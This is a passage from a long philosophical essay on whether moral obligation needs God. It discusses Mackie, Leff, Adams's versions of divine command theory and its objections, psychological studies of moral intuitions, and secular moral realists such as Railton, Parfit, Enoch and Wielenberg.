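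The reader asks whether commitment to God is such a supreme value. Abraham is willing to call it a meta-value but denies that particular duties follow from it as separate values. If a man vows not to eat bread, and the Bible forbids him to break his word, eating bread is a case of breaking his word, not a violation of a second prohibition. Likewise, commitment to God just is commitment to all of God's commands, and it needs no prior value. Abraham says the same of commitment to morality. If he is right, the demand for a further value gives no reason to look beyond morality to God.

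The Christian philosopher Paul Copan, in *God, Naturalism, and the Foundations of Morality*, also thinks that people can know without argument that it is wrong to torture babies for fun. Someone who cannot see this, he says, is morally dysfunctional. On this view, the regress of justification ends without an appeal to God. A believer who accepts this can still say that God *explains* why torture is wrong, but the argument can no longer rest on the lack of a justification for human choices. It has to show that moral truths need an explanation and that God is a better one than the alternatives.

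### Mackie's odd values

Mackie, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, made an argument that could be used in such a case. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that there are no objective values. The New York Review of Books reported that he did not think the study of moral language could settle whether such values exist. He agreed that people who call torture wrong mean to state an objective fact, but he held that there are no such facts, so their claims are false.

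His main reason is the argument from "queerness", by which he meant strangeness. It has three parts:

- **What objective values would be.** The fact that torture is wrong would have to give everyone a reason not to torture, whatever they happen to want. Nothing else that we know of makes demands simply by existing.
- **How anyone would know about them.** We could not see or measure such facts, so we would need a special faculty unlike our other ways of knowing things.
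- **How they would relate to ordinary facts.** People say that an act is wrong because it is cruel. Mackie asks what in the world the word "because" could stand for here.

Mackie thought that Price had suggested the best reply. Price had argued that the senses do not give us our ideas of number, identity or necessity either, so moral ideas are no more suspect than those. Mackie answered that philosophers should try to explain those ideas in terms of experience, and that any that could not be explained this way might be as doubtful as objective values.

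In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), published shortly after his death, Mackie argued that objective values tied to natural facts, if they exist, make it more probable that there is a god. He wrote that they would be such an odd combination that they would be most unlikely to arise without an all-powerful god to create them. This conclusion pleased his opponents, but Mackie did not become a believer, because he still denied that such values exist. The title of Goldsworthy's *God or Mackie?* (1985) states the choice that this seems to leave.

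Mackie conceded less than the regress argument needs. He allowed that objective values would make God's existence more probable, but evidence can raise a probability and still leave it low. He also assumed that objective values would have to arise somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Richard Swinburne, a Christian, thinks the basic moral truths are necessary. If they could not have been otherwise, no one had to create them. So Swinburne thinks that moral facts by themselves make God's existence only slightly more likely.

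It is also unclear whether adding God makes the values less strange. Mackie was puzzled by demands that give everyone a reason to act, regardless of what they want. Duties might seem more natural in a universe governed by a person, since we are familiar with persons who make demands. But ordinary people's demands do not give everyone such a reason, so we still need an explanation of why God's would.

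### Whether Leff exempts God by definition

Leff expects that a critic could ask his question about God's commands too. He replies that in a system based on God, we are in the position of a triangle, not of the mathematician who defines it as having three sides. We do not *define* God's word as beyond question. God has made us beings for whom adultery is wrong, and we have no place outside the system from which to judge it.

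That describes what it would be like for God to have the authority, but it does not explain how he could have it. Leff had said that words create duties only if rules give the speaker the power to do so, and then made God the exception. He defends the exception by saying that the pronouncements of an all-knowing, all-powerful and infinitely good being must be true and effective. None of these three attributes explains God's authority. An all-knowing being would know whether adultery is wrong, but its knowledge would not make adultery wrong. An all-powerful being would get its way, but Leff himself rejects the idea that whoever gets his way is right. And if God is infinitely good, we can ask what his goodness consists in, as Leibniz did.

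Leff also says that anything that took God's place would *be* God. If "God" just means whatever could end the challenge, then it is true by definition that only God could end it, and it remains open whether God is a creator, a person or a set of basic moral truths. If "God" means the creator of the world, Leff needs to show that a creator's word has an authority that everything else lacks.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a version of the prior-obligation objection. According to Moshe Halbertal's summary, as quoted in First Things' *Religion Without God*, anyone who obeys God out of gratitude relies on a value that cannot come from God's will. Lewis had tried to avoid the objection by giving no reason at all. Lesnick's *The Reality of Moral Imperatives in Liberal Religion* (2013) quotes his remark that the answer to why we should obey God is in the last resort "I am". It is consistent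 to stop there, but people who say that promises bind simply because they are promises also stop without giving a further reason.

Lesnick adds that believing that God exists does not make any *particular* moral judgment unchallengeable, because people still have to work out what God wills. An opponent who accepts God's authority can ask "sez who?" about the interpretation. This practical difficulty does not affect the claim about what makes moral truths true, but it weakens Leff's suggestion that God would give people rules they could simply find.

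### Johnson and Calhoun in defence

Phillip Johnson, a law professor at Berkeley, turned Leff's closing lines into an argument for God in *Nihilism and the End of Law* (First Things, 1993). Leff had said that evil is real and that only a supreme evaluator could make it so. Johnson concluded that such an evaluator exists. He said that when sound logic leads to a contradiction, a premise must be false, and he thought the false premise was that God does not exist.

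Calhoun doubts that the closing lines are good evidence against Leff, because "Sez who?" follows them. He finds better examples in Leff's unfinished law dictionary, where Leff remarks that an "abnormal" Nazi storm trooper would probably be a much better person than a normal one. Calhoun thinks Johnson's criticism applies to Leff if Leff meant this as an objective truth.

An atheist who is surer that mass murder is evil than that every value needs an evaluator can also answer Johnson by rejecting the claim about evaluators, without giving up either atheism or the belief that mass murder is evil. Johnson also admits that every chain of reasoning begins from premises that it does not justify. He uses this to defend starting from God, but the same point equally allows someone else to start from the wrongness of cruelty.

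Calhoun's own defence is the fullest. He calls Leff's critique irrefutable but incomplete, because Leff never argued that God does not exist and so had no right to ignore the possibility that he does. Mostly, Calhoun puts Leff's question to later secular writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, holds that good moral reasons concern what makes people better or worse off, and that we must treat others as we demand that they treat us. Calhoun asks who says so. Dworkin had written that if people cannot help believing something wholeheartedly, they had better believe it, and Calhoun objects that this rests moral truth on conviction. But Dworkin was describing when people are entitled to go on believing something, and he had denied that believing it makes it true.

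Calhoun also considers what would follow if God were evil. He answers that nobody could have grounds for saying so, since without God there are no definitive judgments of right and wrong, and so no basis for calling something evil if God calls it good. This reply uses the conclusion of Leff's argument to protect the argument from a counterexample. It also implies what Leibniz found shocking, that God could make it just to condemn an innocent person. Calhoun could reply that God is too good to will this, but he would then face Kant's dilemma about what God's goodness consists in.

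## Since 1973: divine command theory restated to meet the objections

Philosophers of religion began working on Kant's dilemma about God's goodness well before Calhoun wrote. The American philosopher Robert Adams tied duty to the commands of a *loving* God, an option Kant had overlooked. He published three versions of the theory, in 1973, 1979 and 1999, and much of the recent debate starts from one of them.

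### 1973: what believers mean by "wrong"

In the 1973 version, Adams proposed that when some Jewish and Christian believers call an act wrong, part of what they mean is that it is contrary to God's commands. They also express their opposition to it. In *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* (1979), Adams explains how these two parts of the meaning could conflict. Suppose God commanded him to make inflicting suffering on other people his chief aim in life, just because God said so. Disobedience would be contrary to God's commands, but Adams could not bring himself to oppose it, and he would not call it wrong.

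Believers are confident that God is loving and will never command cruelty, so the conflict does not arise in practice. Adams at first thought that if a believer lost this confidence, his concept of wrongness would "break down" and he would stop calling anything wrong. Adams later came to agree with Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religious ethics, who objected that believers also hold many firm beliefs about wrongness that do not mention God, which is why a command to be cruel would shock them.

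On this version, the regress stops at the meaning of "wrong". Asking these believers why it is wrong to do what a loving God forbids would be like asking why bachelors are unmarried. But this answer doesn't help anyone who means something else by "wrong". Mark Murphy adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theological voluntarism (revised May 2025), that a believer who says an act is wrong and an atheist who denies it would not really be disagreeing, because they would be using the word in different senses. Many thoughtful Jews and Christians also deny that wrongness depends on God's commands, and they do not seem to be misusing the word.

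### 1979: wrongness and water

Adams then gave up the claim about meaning and borrowed an idea from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In Putnam's example, visitors from space arrive with a clear, tasteless liquid that dissolves sugar and salt. English speakers in 1750 might have called it water. If its formula was something long and complicated rather than H2O, they would have been mistaken, even though nobody could yet have told the difference. People who know the word "water" know only that it stands for whatever has the same nature as the stuff they have been calling "water". Chemists had to discover that nature. But given that water is H2O, nothing else could have been water. So some necessary truths cannot be discovered just by thinking about what a word means.

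Adams thinks the nature of wrongness is a truth of this kind. The concept, which believers and atheists share, describes only a role: wrongness is a property of actions, people generally oppose acts they think have it, it gives them a reason to oppose those acts, and some acts, such as torture for fun, have it. Which property best fills the role is a further question. Adams suggests that theists identify wrongness with being contrary to a loving God's commands. This property does not depend on human opinion, it fits most of what people already think is wrong, and God could have made people able to detect it. In another essay, Adams (1979) says the theory is also easier to understand than Moore's, because nobody seems to be acquainted with simple non-natural properties, while we have at least some idea of what a command is.

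This version takes up a possibility that Price and Moore had left open. People can sensibly wonder whether what God forbids is wrong even if the two are identical, just as they could once wonder whether water was H2O. The regress now stops at an identity, which is an example of what Schroeder calls the Constitutive Model. Heathwood objects that the identity claim is itself a moral truth that nothing explains. The claim also has rivals of the same form, since a utilitarian can say that wrongness is the property of failing to produce the most happiness. Adams's argument for his own identity claim is addressed to people who already believe in a loving God, so it cannot serve as the last step of an argument that such a God exists.

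### Why only obligation

Adams, and eventually most other leading voluntarists, applied the theory only to obligation and closely related notions, such as permission. They did not claim that God's will makes things good or makes character traits virtues. Philip Quinn, who in 1978 had defended a theory covering all moral properties, later accepted the restriction.

Distinguishing what is good from what is a duty allows a voluntarist to answer both halves of the Euthyphro dilemma. Lying damages trust and honesty is good for people, whatever God commands, so God has a reason to command honesty and his command is not arbitrary. Honesty becomes a duty only when he commands it, as in Korsgaard's example of the required logic course. Calling God good is not empty either, because his goodness consists in being loving, just and faithful, not in obeying his own commands.

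The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that justice is a matter of what people are morally required to do, so a voluntarist cannot say that God was just before he required anything. Murphy thinks the voluntarist can answer by comparing justice with temperance. A person can see that temperance is excellent and still wonder whether she has a duty to be temperate, and perhaps the same holds for justice. This is harder to believe of justice, since treating someone unjustly already seems to wrong him. A voluntarist could avoid the problem by relying on God's love alone.

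Some arbitrariness may remain, because God's reasons might not settle every detail, as Scotus thought about the day of worship. This does not trouble Murphy, since many ordinary duties already depend on accidents, such as whom we happen to have met. A more careful critic may object that every moral fact should either be necessary or follow from a deeper moral fact, and that a duty God could just as well not have imposed meets neither condition. Murphy answers that God's command, together with the necessary connection between commands and duties, still explains such a duty. He adds that even a necessary moral truth may need an explanation. If so, a critic who ends the regress at necessary moral principles has not shown that it had to end there.

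### God as the standard of goodness

Restricting the theory to obligation leaves open what makes things good. In a 1990 essay, William Alston proposed that God himself is the standard. He compared God with the metal bar that defined the metre until 1960. A table was a metre long because it matched the bar, but the bar did not have to match anything else. Similarly, in his view, people are good to the extent that they are like God, and God does not have to meet any further standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* lists "Alston's Advice" among the main responses to the Euthyphro dilemma.

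Adams developed a similar view in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He held that God is the supreme Good, that other things are good by resembling him, and that an act is wrong if it violates the commands of a God fit for that role. The regress now stops at a particular being, because God's goodness has no further source.

The comparison with the metre also shows a difficulty with this view. Any other bar would have served as well, and nobody admired the one in France for being a metre long, but believers admire God and can usually say why. In 2012, Jeremy Koons argued that Alston and Adams leave nothing that could make God's goodness intelligible. If love is good only because God is loving, then God's love cannot be what makes him good.

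Morriston (2009) raises a similar objection in *What if God commanded something terrible*. If "the Good" is just another name for God, then "God is good" means only that God is God, which does not rule out his being cruel. If instead the Good is God's *nature*, then it seems to consist of properties such as mercy, compassion and justice. Those properties would make anyone who had them good, so a compassionate woman would be good even if there were no God. Morriston thinks the only escape is the traditional doctrine that God is identical with his own nature, which he finds hard to make sense of.

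Adams could answer with his water analogy again and say that people admired compassion long before they had any theory of it, but that they were admiring a likeness to God. This is consistent, but it implies that compassion would not be good if God did not exist. People who find that incredible will prefer to say that compassion is good in itself, a claim they also leave unexplained but already believed.

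### Why anyone should obey

Adams's identity claim answers the prior-obligation objection in the way Schroeder described, without an earlier duty to obey. Quinn's version is more vulnerable to the objection because he held that God's will *causes* duties. Murphy asks why God's will must always have this effect, and Quinn cannot answer that people already have a duty to obey. Murphy also thinks that causing duties is not enough for authority. When someone has authority over us, the fact that she told us to do something is itself a reason to do it, but on Quinn's theory the reason is only the duty that God's will causes.

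Someone may accept the identity and still want to know why she should care about God's demands. Adams (1987), in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, begins with human relationships, which he thinks can explain much about moral motivation and guilt. A woman who values a friendship has a reason to do what her friend asks, and feels guilty if she lets him down. Adams argues that a social theory of obligation works better if it includes God as the most important participant in these relationships. On this view, the reason to obey God is the value of the relationship with him, not a prior duty to obey.

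C. Stephen Evans reviews the main objections to the theory in *God and Moral Obligation* (2013). He too holds that there can be good reasons to obey God that are not themselves moral duties. Gratitude to a creator, for example, may be good without being obligatory. Evans also argues that God can ensure that the balance of reasons always favours doing one's duty. Appealing to reasons that are not duties avoids the circle in the prior-obligation objection, but critics can then ask why reasons this strong need a command to become duties.

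John Hare instead accepts that one principle comes before any command, Scotus's principle that God is to be loved. Anyone who understands the words can know that it is true, since "God" means the supremely good being. To love God is to want what he wants for us, so it includes obeying him. This solution is like Barbeyrac's, except that it relies on God's goodness rather than on gratitude. The regress stops at a self-evident principle, as it does for Price and Ross, who would say that the duty to keep promises is just as evident.

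Hare says that duties supervene on God's commands, so that duties never differ unless the commands do. Murphy points out that duties would also supervene on the commands if they did not depend on God at all but God always commanded people to do them. So Hare needs a stronger relation between commands and duties to make the theory voluntarist.

### Terrible commands

Morriston imagines that God commands people to sacrifice randomly selected ten-year-olds every year, in a ritual that causes them long and terrible pain. His argument is:

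1. According to divine command theory, whatever God commands is obligatory.
2. God could command the sacrifice.
3. So if the theory is true, the sacrifice could be obligatory.
4. The sacrifice could not be obligatory.
5. So the theory is false.

Defenders usually reject premise 2 because they think God is good by nature and could not give such a command. Morriston replies that a being who could do everything God can do and also command the sacrifice would be more powerful than God. He admits that this is not decisive, since a believer can say that God has as much power as perfect goodness allows. That answer depends on an account of God's goodness that excludes cruelty, so it faces the same difficulties about the standard.

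Other critics argue that the theory still implies that if God commanded the sacrifice, it would be obligatory, and that this is false even if God could never command it. On a standard logic of conditionals, any statement about what would follow if something impossible happened is trivially true. Morriston thinks that some of these statements are more than trivially true. Davis and Franks (2015) reply in *Counterpossibles and the 'Terrible' Divine Command Deity* that his way of assessing them is flawed. Even if he is right about the logic, other theories have similar implications. A consequentialist must say that sacrificing children would be a duty if it did the most good, and it is not clear that it could never do so.

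Adams does not claim to have proved that God could not command something evil. On his theory, a God who commanded the sacrifice would not be loving, so his commands would not create duties and disobeying him would not be wrong. But there would also be no loving God to forbid the sacrifice, so obeying would not be wrong either. Morriston thinks this alone is a good reason to reject the theory. In his view, causing intense and prolonged suffering always counts morally against an act, and this could not have been otherwise.

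Adams makes this result easier to accept in two ways. First, he says that the loving God who actually exists disapproves of cruelty even in imaginary worlds where God does not exist. Second, he separates the question "what if God *had* commanded this?" from "what if we *learned* that God has commanded it?" If a believer seemed to learn that God wanted children sacrificed, she should conclude that the message did not come from God, or else that divine command theory is false. Similarly, if chemists discovered that the liquid in our rivers was not H2O, they would revise their theory of water rather than conclude that the rivers contained no water. Adams admires the Purka clan, who apparently changed gods rather than give their tribal god the human sacrifices he demanded.

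This shows that someone who accepts Adams's theory can be as sure as anyone else that cruelty is wrong, and would never have to give up that belief because of an alleged revelation. But Morriston's objection concerns what *makes* cruelty wrong, and Adams still has to say that cruelty would not be wrong in a world without a loving God.

James Rissler accepts that God might have good reasons, which no human could understand, for a terrible command. He thinks that a man who finds it impossible to doubt that God has told him to torture a child should obey, and that everyone else should try to stop him. Morriston replies that the man's fellow believers also know that God is good and mysterious. The man differs from them only in being unable to get rid of his belief about the command, which Morriston considers a symptom of madness rather than evidence that the command came from God.

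### Whether people think God could change morality

Morriston relies on the intuition that some moral truths could not have been different. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share it. In *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, Reinecke and Solomon (2023) interviewed 129 American children aged four to nine by video call. Each child heard six stories in which two characters disagreed about a widely shared moral rule (e.g. whether it is okay to stomp on someone's foot), a more controversial one (e.g. whether it is okay to steal food for a hungry person), or a physical fact (e.g. whether germs are smaller than houses). The child chose a side, then said whether God could make the opposite true and how sure they were.

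The researchers scored the answers from 1 (very sure that God could not) to 8 (very sure that he could). On average, both the younger children (aged four to six) and the older children (aged seven to nine) said that God could not change widely shared moral rules. The older children were much more confident of this than they were about physical facts, by about one standard deviation. Their average answer about physical facts was close to the middle of the scale, so they did not clearly think that God could change those either. The younger children gave similar answers for all three kinds of claim, which suggests that they did not treat morality as special. Some children may have said that God *could* not do something when they meant that he *would* not.

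The results for adults are inconsistent. *Immutable morality* (Reinecke and Horne, 2018) reports two experiments in which people said that not even God could make some wrong acts right, although they thought he could make physically and even logically impossible things happen. But *Peoples (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, reports that people called it impossible to change basic moral truths and also said that God could change them, whatever their own religious views.

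Even a clear result would not count strongly against Adams, since a believer may think, as most voluntarists now do, that a God who is loving by nature cannot make cruelty right. Earlier studies that Reinecke and Solomon review come closer to the disputed point. Children from various religious backgrounds said in these studies that stealing would still be wrong if God had commanded it. That conflicts with Adams's theory if the command shows that God is not loving. But Adams could reply that we cannot learn the nature of wrongness from our intuitions, just as people in 1750 could not learn the nature of water from theirs.

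### People who receive no command

By 1999, Adams held that a divine command has to be communicated, like any other command. God must produce a sign, intend it as a command, and make it one that its audience could understand as that command. *In Defence of the Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory*, by the legal philosopher John Danaher, argues that this leaves many people without moral obligations, because God's commands bind only people who can know about them and reasonable non-believers cannot. This consequence is very hard to believe.

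The usual reply is that God speaks to everyone through conscience. Glenn Peoples, a defender of the theory, says that a person can learn from her conscience that murder is wrong without knowing what a conscience is or who gave it to her. Erik Wielenberg answers that making someone believe she has a duty is different from commanding her to fulfil it. A parent who secretly hypnotised his daughter into thinking she ought to tidy her room, for example, would not have told her to tidy it.

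Evans compares the non-believer to a hiker lost near the border between Iraq and Iran, who sees a sign forbidding him to leave the path. He does not know whether Iraq, Iran or a private landowner put it up, but he can reasonably conclude that he ought to stay on the path. The example shows that someone can receive a command without knowing who gave it. But the hiker can see that the sign is a command, and many non-believers do not experience their conscience as one.

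Danaher goes further and claims that people must know the source of a duty. He compares moral duties with organic food, which shoppers can recognise only if a label tells them how it was produced. This requirement is too strong. The food would still be organic without the label, as Danaher admits, and people recognised water before they knew what it was made of. Similarly, a non-believer could recognise a duty without knowing that it came from God. But on Adams's 1999 theory, the duty does not exist unless God's command has been conveyed, so the objection is a bigger problem for him than for someone who holds only the 1979 theory.

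Wielenberg extends the objection to psychopaths. If they lack a working conscience, God has apparently not commanded them to do anything, so a psychopath who commits murder violates no duty. Baggett (2023) summarises two replies in *God and Ethics*. Adam Johnson notes that experts disagree about whether psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong or can tell but lack the usual feelings about it. He argues that research supports the second view, and that God could in any case inform them through reason, parents or society. Christopher Pruett thinks there is good reason to doubt or suspend judgment about whether psychopaths have moral duties. He adds that if psychopaths are a problem for divine command theory, they are equally a problem for Wielenberg's own view that moral facts do not require God.

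Johnson's reply helps only if learning a rule from one's parents counts as receiving a command from God. Pruett's comparison with Wielenberg depends on whether people can have duties they cannot grasp. If they can, a realist can say that murder is wrong for the psychopath whether or not he knows it, because its wrongness does not have to be communicated to anyone. If not, both theories have the same problem.

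Voluntarists can avoid most of these difficulties by saying that duties depend on what God *wants* people to do, whether or not he commands it. Murphy notes that married people often think they ought to do what their spouse wants even when they haven't been told to. A man who leaves his wife to empty the dishwasher cannot excuse himself by saying that she never ordered him to help. Adams objects that it would be unpleasant of God to hold people guilty for failing to guess his wishes.

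Murphy has also suggested that God might be a rule-maker rather than a commander. Since H. L. A. Hart's work in 1961, most legal philosophers have held that laws are rules, not commands. If they are right, the comparison between morality and law, which made a lawgiver seem necessary, does not support divine *command* theory. A rule might also bind people who have never heard of it, as tax law does. Murphy says the proposal is too new for philosophers to have tested it properly.

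### Whether believers have a reason to hold the theory

Murphy is sympathetic to explaining morality by God, but he doubts that the restricted theory has enough support. Its defenders accept that goodness and virtue do not depend on God's will. He asks why they need a divine command to explain obligation if they can explain goodness and virtue without one.

Adams answers that obligation is social and arises from demands. Murphy agrees that demands can create obligations when they come from someone with authority. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority's order gives people a "protected reason", which is a reason to do something together with a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. But other things may also give people such reasons. A woman who has promised to drive a friend to the airport has a reason to go and a reason to ignore her wish to stay in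 bed. It is hard to see what it would mean to add that she has no *obligation* to go until someone commands it. Murphy thinks the disagreement would then be only about words.

A voluntarist may give up the claim about demands and say instead that an obligation requires someone entitled to hold us to account. Murphy replies that God could hold people to account for breaking moral rules that his commands did not create. Voluntarists also need to explain what entitles God to do this, since greater power and knowledge are not enough.

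It is also unclear why only God would have this entitlement. The friend who misses his flight can reasonably complain to the woman who promised to drive him. Wielenberg argued in 2022 that, by Adams's own criteria, such human relationships are enough for moral obligation. Adams could answer that human communities sometimes demand terrible things or fail to object to them. But people can be entitled to object even when nobody does, so this answer does not show that the entitlement must belong to God.

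Natural law theorists, including Murphy, and philosophers who treat God as a model to imitate can hold that moral truths depend on God without holding that his commands create duties. So someone convinced that God is the source of morality still needs a separate reason to think he is its lawgiver.

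## Since 1986: moral realism without a lawgiver

Mackie thought that an atheist should give up objective values, but most atheist philosophers have kept them. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 members of philosophy departments in 2009. According to Thinking to Believe's *What philosophers believe about God, morality, et al* (2013), 56.4% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and only 14.6% towards theism. So even if every theist was a realist, about three in four realists were not theists.

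In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers introduce the follow-up survey, which covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.07% favored moral realism and 26.12% favored anti-realism. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 59% of the atheists were realists, only slightly below the overall figure.

Theism and moral realism do not seem closely correlated. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers the 2009 survey, links realism most strongly with the view that moral judgments are beliefs (0.562) and with belief in objective aesthetic value (0.411). The eight strongest correlations do not include one between realism and theism. But the surveys did not define "moral realism", so some of these realists may be constructivists in the stricter sense.

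Realists who do without a lawgiver still have to say where the regress ends, and they disagree about it.

### Ending in natural facts

Naturalists end the regress with the kind of facts that the sciences study. Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) starts with what is good for a single person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his body and his situation, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids instead. For Railton, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, whatever he wants now. Railton explains moral rightness in a similar way, as what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

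Richard Boyd's "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988) treats goodness as something like health. Health depends on several things, such as a sound heart and sound lungs, which tend to support each other. Friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life meet human needs and also tend to support each other, and Boyd identifies goodness with this cluster. He thinks "good" refers to the cluster because the cluster regulates how people use the word. Andrew Sepielli, in *Ethics has no foundation*, illustrates this theory of reference with the word "cat", which refers to cats because their comings and goings regulate how we use it.

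Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) begins with plants and animals. An oak with shallow roots is defective, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it is defective too, because wolves live by hunting together. Human beings live by cooperating and need to rely on each other's word, so a person who breaks promises for no good reason is also defective.

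All three reject the assumption that only something with moral authority can confer it. If someone asks Boyd why this cluster is goodness, he can answer that they are the same thing, as water is H2O. Adams gave the same kind of answer about God's commands. So a voluntarist who relies on such an identity cannot object when naturalists do the same.

Naturalists also face the voluntarist's difficulties. In 1995, John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should do its share of the hunting. Telling the wolf what wolves need does not obviously answer the question. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another problem by imagining a second Earth, where a different natural property regulates the use of "good". Suppose people here call acts good when they have good results, and people there call acts good when they follow certain rules. On Boyd's theory, the two peoples would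 be talking about different things and could not disagree about whether an act is good, though they seem to. In a passage quoted in Jason Kawall's *Moral Realism and Arbitrariness* (2005), Horgan and Timmons add that both properties exist on our own Earth, and that a shared concern for flourishing and impartiality is too vague to settle which one "good" refers to.

### Leaving the question to moral reasoning

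T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit thought that ethics needs no outside support. Scanlon's *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014) compares it with mathematics. We can work out by arithmetic whether there is a prime number between 14 and 18 without first finding numbers in the physical world, and we can work out whether a promise is a reason to get out of bed by thinking carefully about reasons. On this view, findings in other subjects can refute a belief about reasons only if the two conflict. Belief in witches conflicts with science because it implies that spells have physical effects, but the belief that someone's pain is a reason to help her has no such implication.

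Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) likewise holds that there are truths about what people have reason to do and that we cannot reduce them to truths of any other sort, but denies that they describe some extra part of reality. On this view, people can explain one moral claim by another, as Ross did, until they reach claims that survive reflection, and it is a mistake to ask for further, non-moral support.

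Sepielli defends a related view and applies it to God. By a "foundation" he means something that supports moral claims without being a moral claim itself. Utilitarianism is not a foundation, because the claim that people ought to promote wellbeing is itself moral. He thinks the same is true of the simple view that acts are wrong if and only if God forbids them. Whether it matters morally that God forbids something is an ordinary moral question, like whether it matters that something makes people unhappy. A voluntarist can add a theory about God's nature, but Sepielli says other moral theories could add something similar.

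Sepielli's explanation of why ethics needs no foundation is more controversial. He recalls William James's story of a man who chases a squirrel round a tree and never gets behind it. People can argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, but both sides expect the world to look the same. Sepielli thinks moral disputes, too, are not about how to picture the world, but that they matter because they affect what people do and feel.

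He then has to say what makes one side right. He imagines an adviser who is ideal in every non-moral respect, and calls a moral belief true if an adviser who held it would advise all and only right actions. He admits that this begs the question, but replies that anyone who believes anything must leave something unexplained, beg the question or accept an endless series, the three outcomes that Agrippa's school listed. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts everything, but it is less useful against someone with opposite moral views, who can give the same definition and use the word "right" in his own way.

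### Laws without lawmakers

Non-naturalists such as Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg hold that moral facts are part of reality and differ from every other kind of fact. In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), which Kawall quotes, Shafer-Landau points out that nobody had to create or accept the laws of mathematics or chemistry to make them true, so "perhaps moral laws do not require lawmakers." He concedes that realists cannot explain why the most basic moral principles are true, but says anyone who insists on an explanation has already assumed that realism is false.

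Moral realism without a lawgiver challenges Anscombe's claim that people who speak of moral law without a legislator are using a word left over from belief in one. Mathematics is a better comparison for morality than chemistry is, because people can reason badly about numbers, just as they can behave badly, but nobody can break a law of chemistry.

Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) adds a positive argument. Physicists believe in electrons because they cannot explain what they observe without them. Enoch argues that people cannot deliberate about what to do without assuming that some answers are better than others. He concludes that they are equally entitled to believe in "irreducibly normative truths", as Wielenberg quotes him in *The Failure of Brown's New Supervenience Argument* (2011). Wizenmann asked Kant whether needing something makes it real, and the same question applies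 to Enoch's argument. Enoch could reply that explaining what we observe is also only a human project.

### Wielenberg on the badness of pain

Wielenberg has developed this position as a direct rival to belief in a lawgiver. *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism* (Wielenberg 2009) begins with states of affairs, which are ways things could be. A state of affairs that obtains is a fact. Some facts could have been otherwise, such as that Alvin Plantinga is a philosopher, while others hold in every possible world, such as that he is not the number two.

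Wielenberg notes that many theists consider God's existence a necessary and brute fact, and also a substantive one, unlike the empty truth that bachelors are unmarried. Those theists therefore already accept that a fact can have all three properties.

Wielenberg thinks that some moral facts are of this type, and calls them basic ethical facts. Suppose a man wants to push a button for fun, and pushing it would torture an innocent person. Pushing it would be wrong, but not if the button only rang a doorbell. The wrongness of torturing innocent people for fun, by contrast, does not depend on how things happen to be. We may be able to explain it by the badness of pain and the moral status of creatures that can feel it. But Wielenberg thinks nothing explains why pain is bad in itself, and not only for its effects. On his view, asking where that fact comes from is like asking a theist where God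 comes from.

A fact can be brute even if people can give evidence for it. In *Is there a defensible atheistic account of moral values?*, Danaher (2014) describes two tests for whether pain is bad, which Wielenberg borrows from other philosophers. We can imagine a universe that contains nothing but the pain and ask whether the pain still seems bad, or imagine that the pain disappears without a trace and ask whether the universe seems better.

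These tests help separate pain from its consequences, but they cannot show that pain's badness has nothing to do with God, because a traditional theist believes that God exists in every possible universe, including the one containing only a pain. Wielenberg objects that theories explaining all value by God leave nothing in creation valuable in itself. In a forum summarised in the Evangelical Philosophical Society's *Philosophia Christi Discusses Erik Wielenberg's "Robust Ethics"* (2019), Murphy accepts this consequence and argues that theists should not mind it.

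### Floating values and shopping lists

William Lane Craig, an American philosopher who often debates atheists in public, wrote with J. P. Moreland that they could hardly understand this sort of realism. We know what it means to call a person just, but they found it bewildering that justice could exist without any people. They complained that such realists leave values "floating in an unintelligible way".

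Wielenberg answers that justice "exists" only in the sense that there are facts about it, such as the fact that giving people what they deserve is just. That could be true before there were any people, in the same way that a rule about how to win at chess could be true before anyone had played.

Craig also accused his opponents of a "shopping list" approach. They help themselves to the claim that pleasure is good, for example, and cannot say why it is. Wielenberg replies that Craig has a list too. These are some of the claims that he thinks each side leaves unexplained:

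| Craig, Moreland and Adams | Wielenberg |
|---|---|
| There is a being worthy of worship. | Pain is intrinsically bad. |
| If the Good commands people to do something, they ought to do it. | It is wrong to inflict pain just for fun. |
| The better the commander's character, the more reason there is to obey. | It is just to give people what they deserve. |

On Adams's theory, God is the Good, so God's existence cannot explain why the Good exists, any more than the existence of H2O explains why there is water. Craig once defended God as "the least arbitrary stopping point", conceding that his explanations also stop somewhere.

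### Does God's existence need less explanation?

William Wainwright argued that the necessary connection between goodness and a certain kind of character needs an explanation and is mysterious without one. At one point he suggested that substantive necessary truths need explanations, though trivial ones do not. Wielenberg replies that this principle would also require an explanation of God's existence. But Wainwright allowed for exceptions and gave two reasons for treating God as one.

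Wainwright first argued that nothing could have caused God to exist, whereas moral facts could have had a cause. His evidence was that divine command theories are not obviously incoherent, so we can conceive of God causing moral facts. Wielenberg answers that we can equally conceive of a universe containing nothing but a stone. If whatever is not obviously incoherent is possible, then such a universe is possible and God might not have existed, which Wainwright denied.

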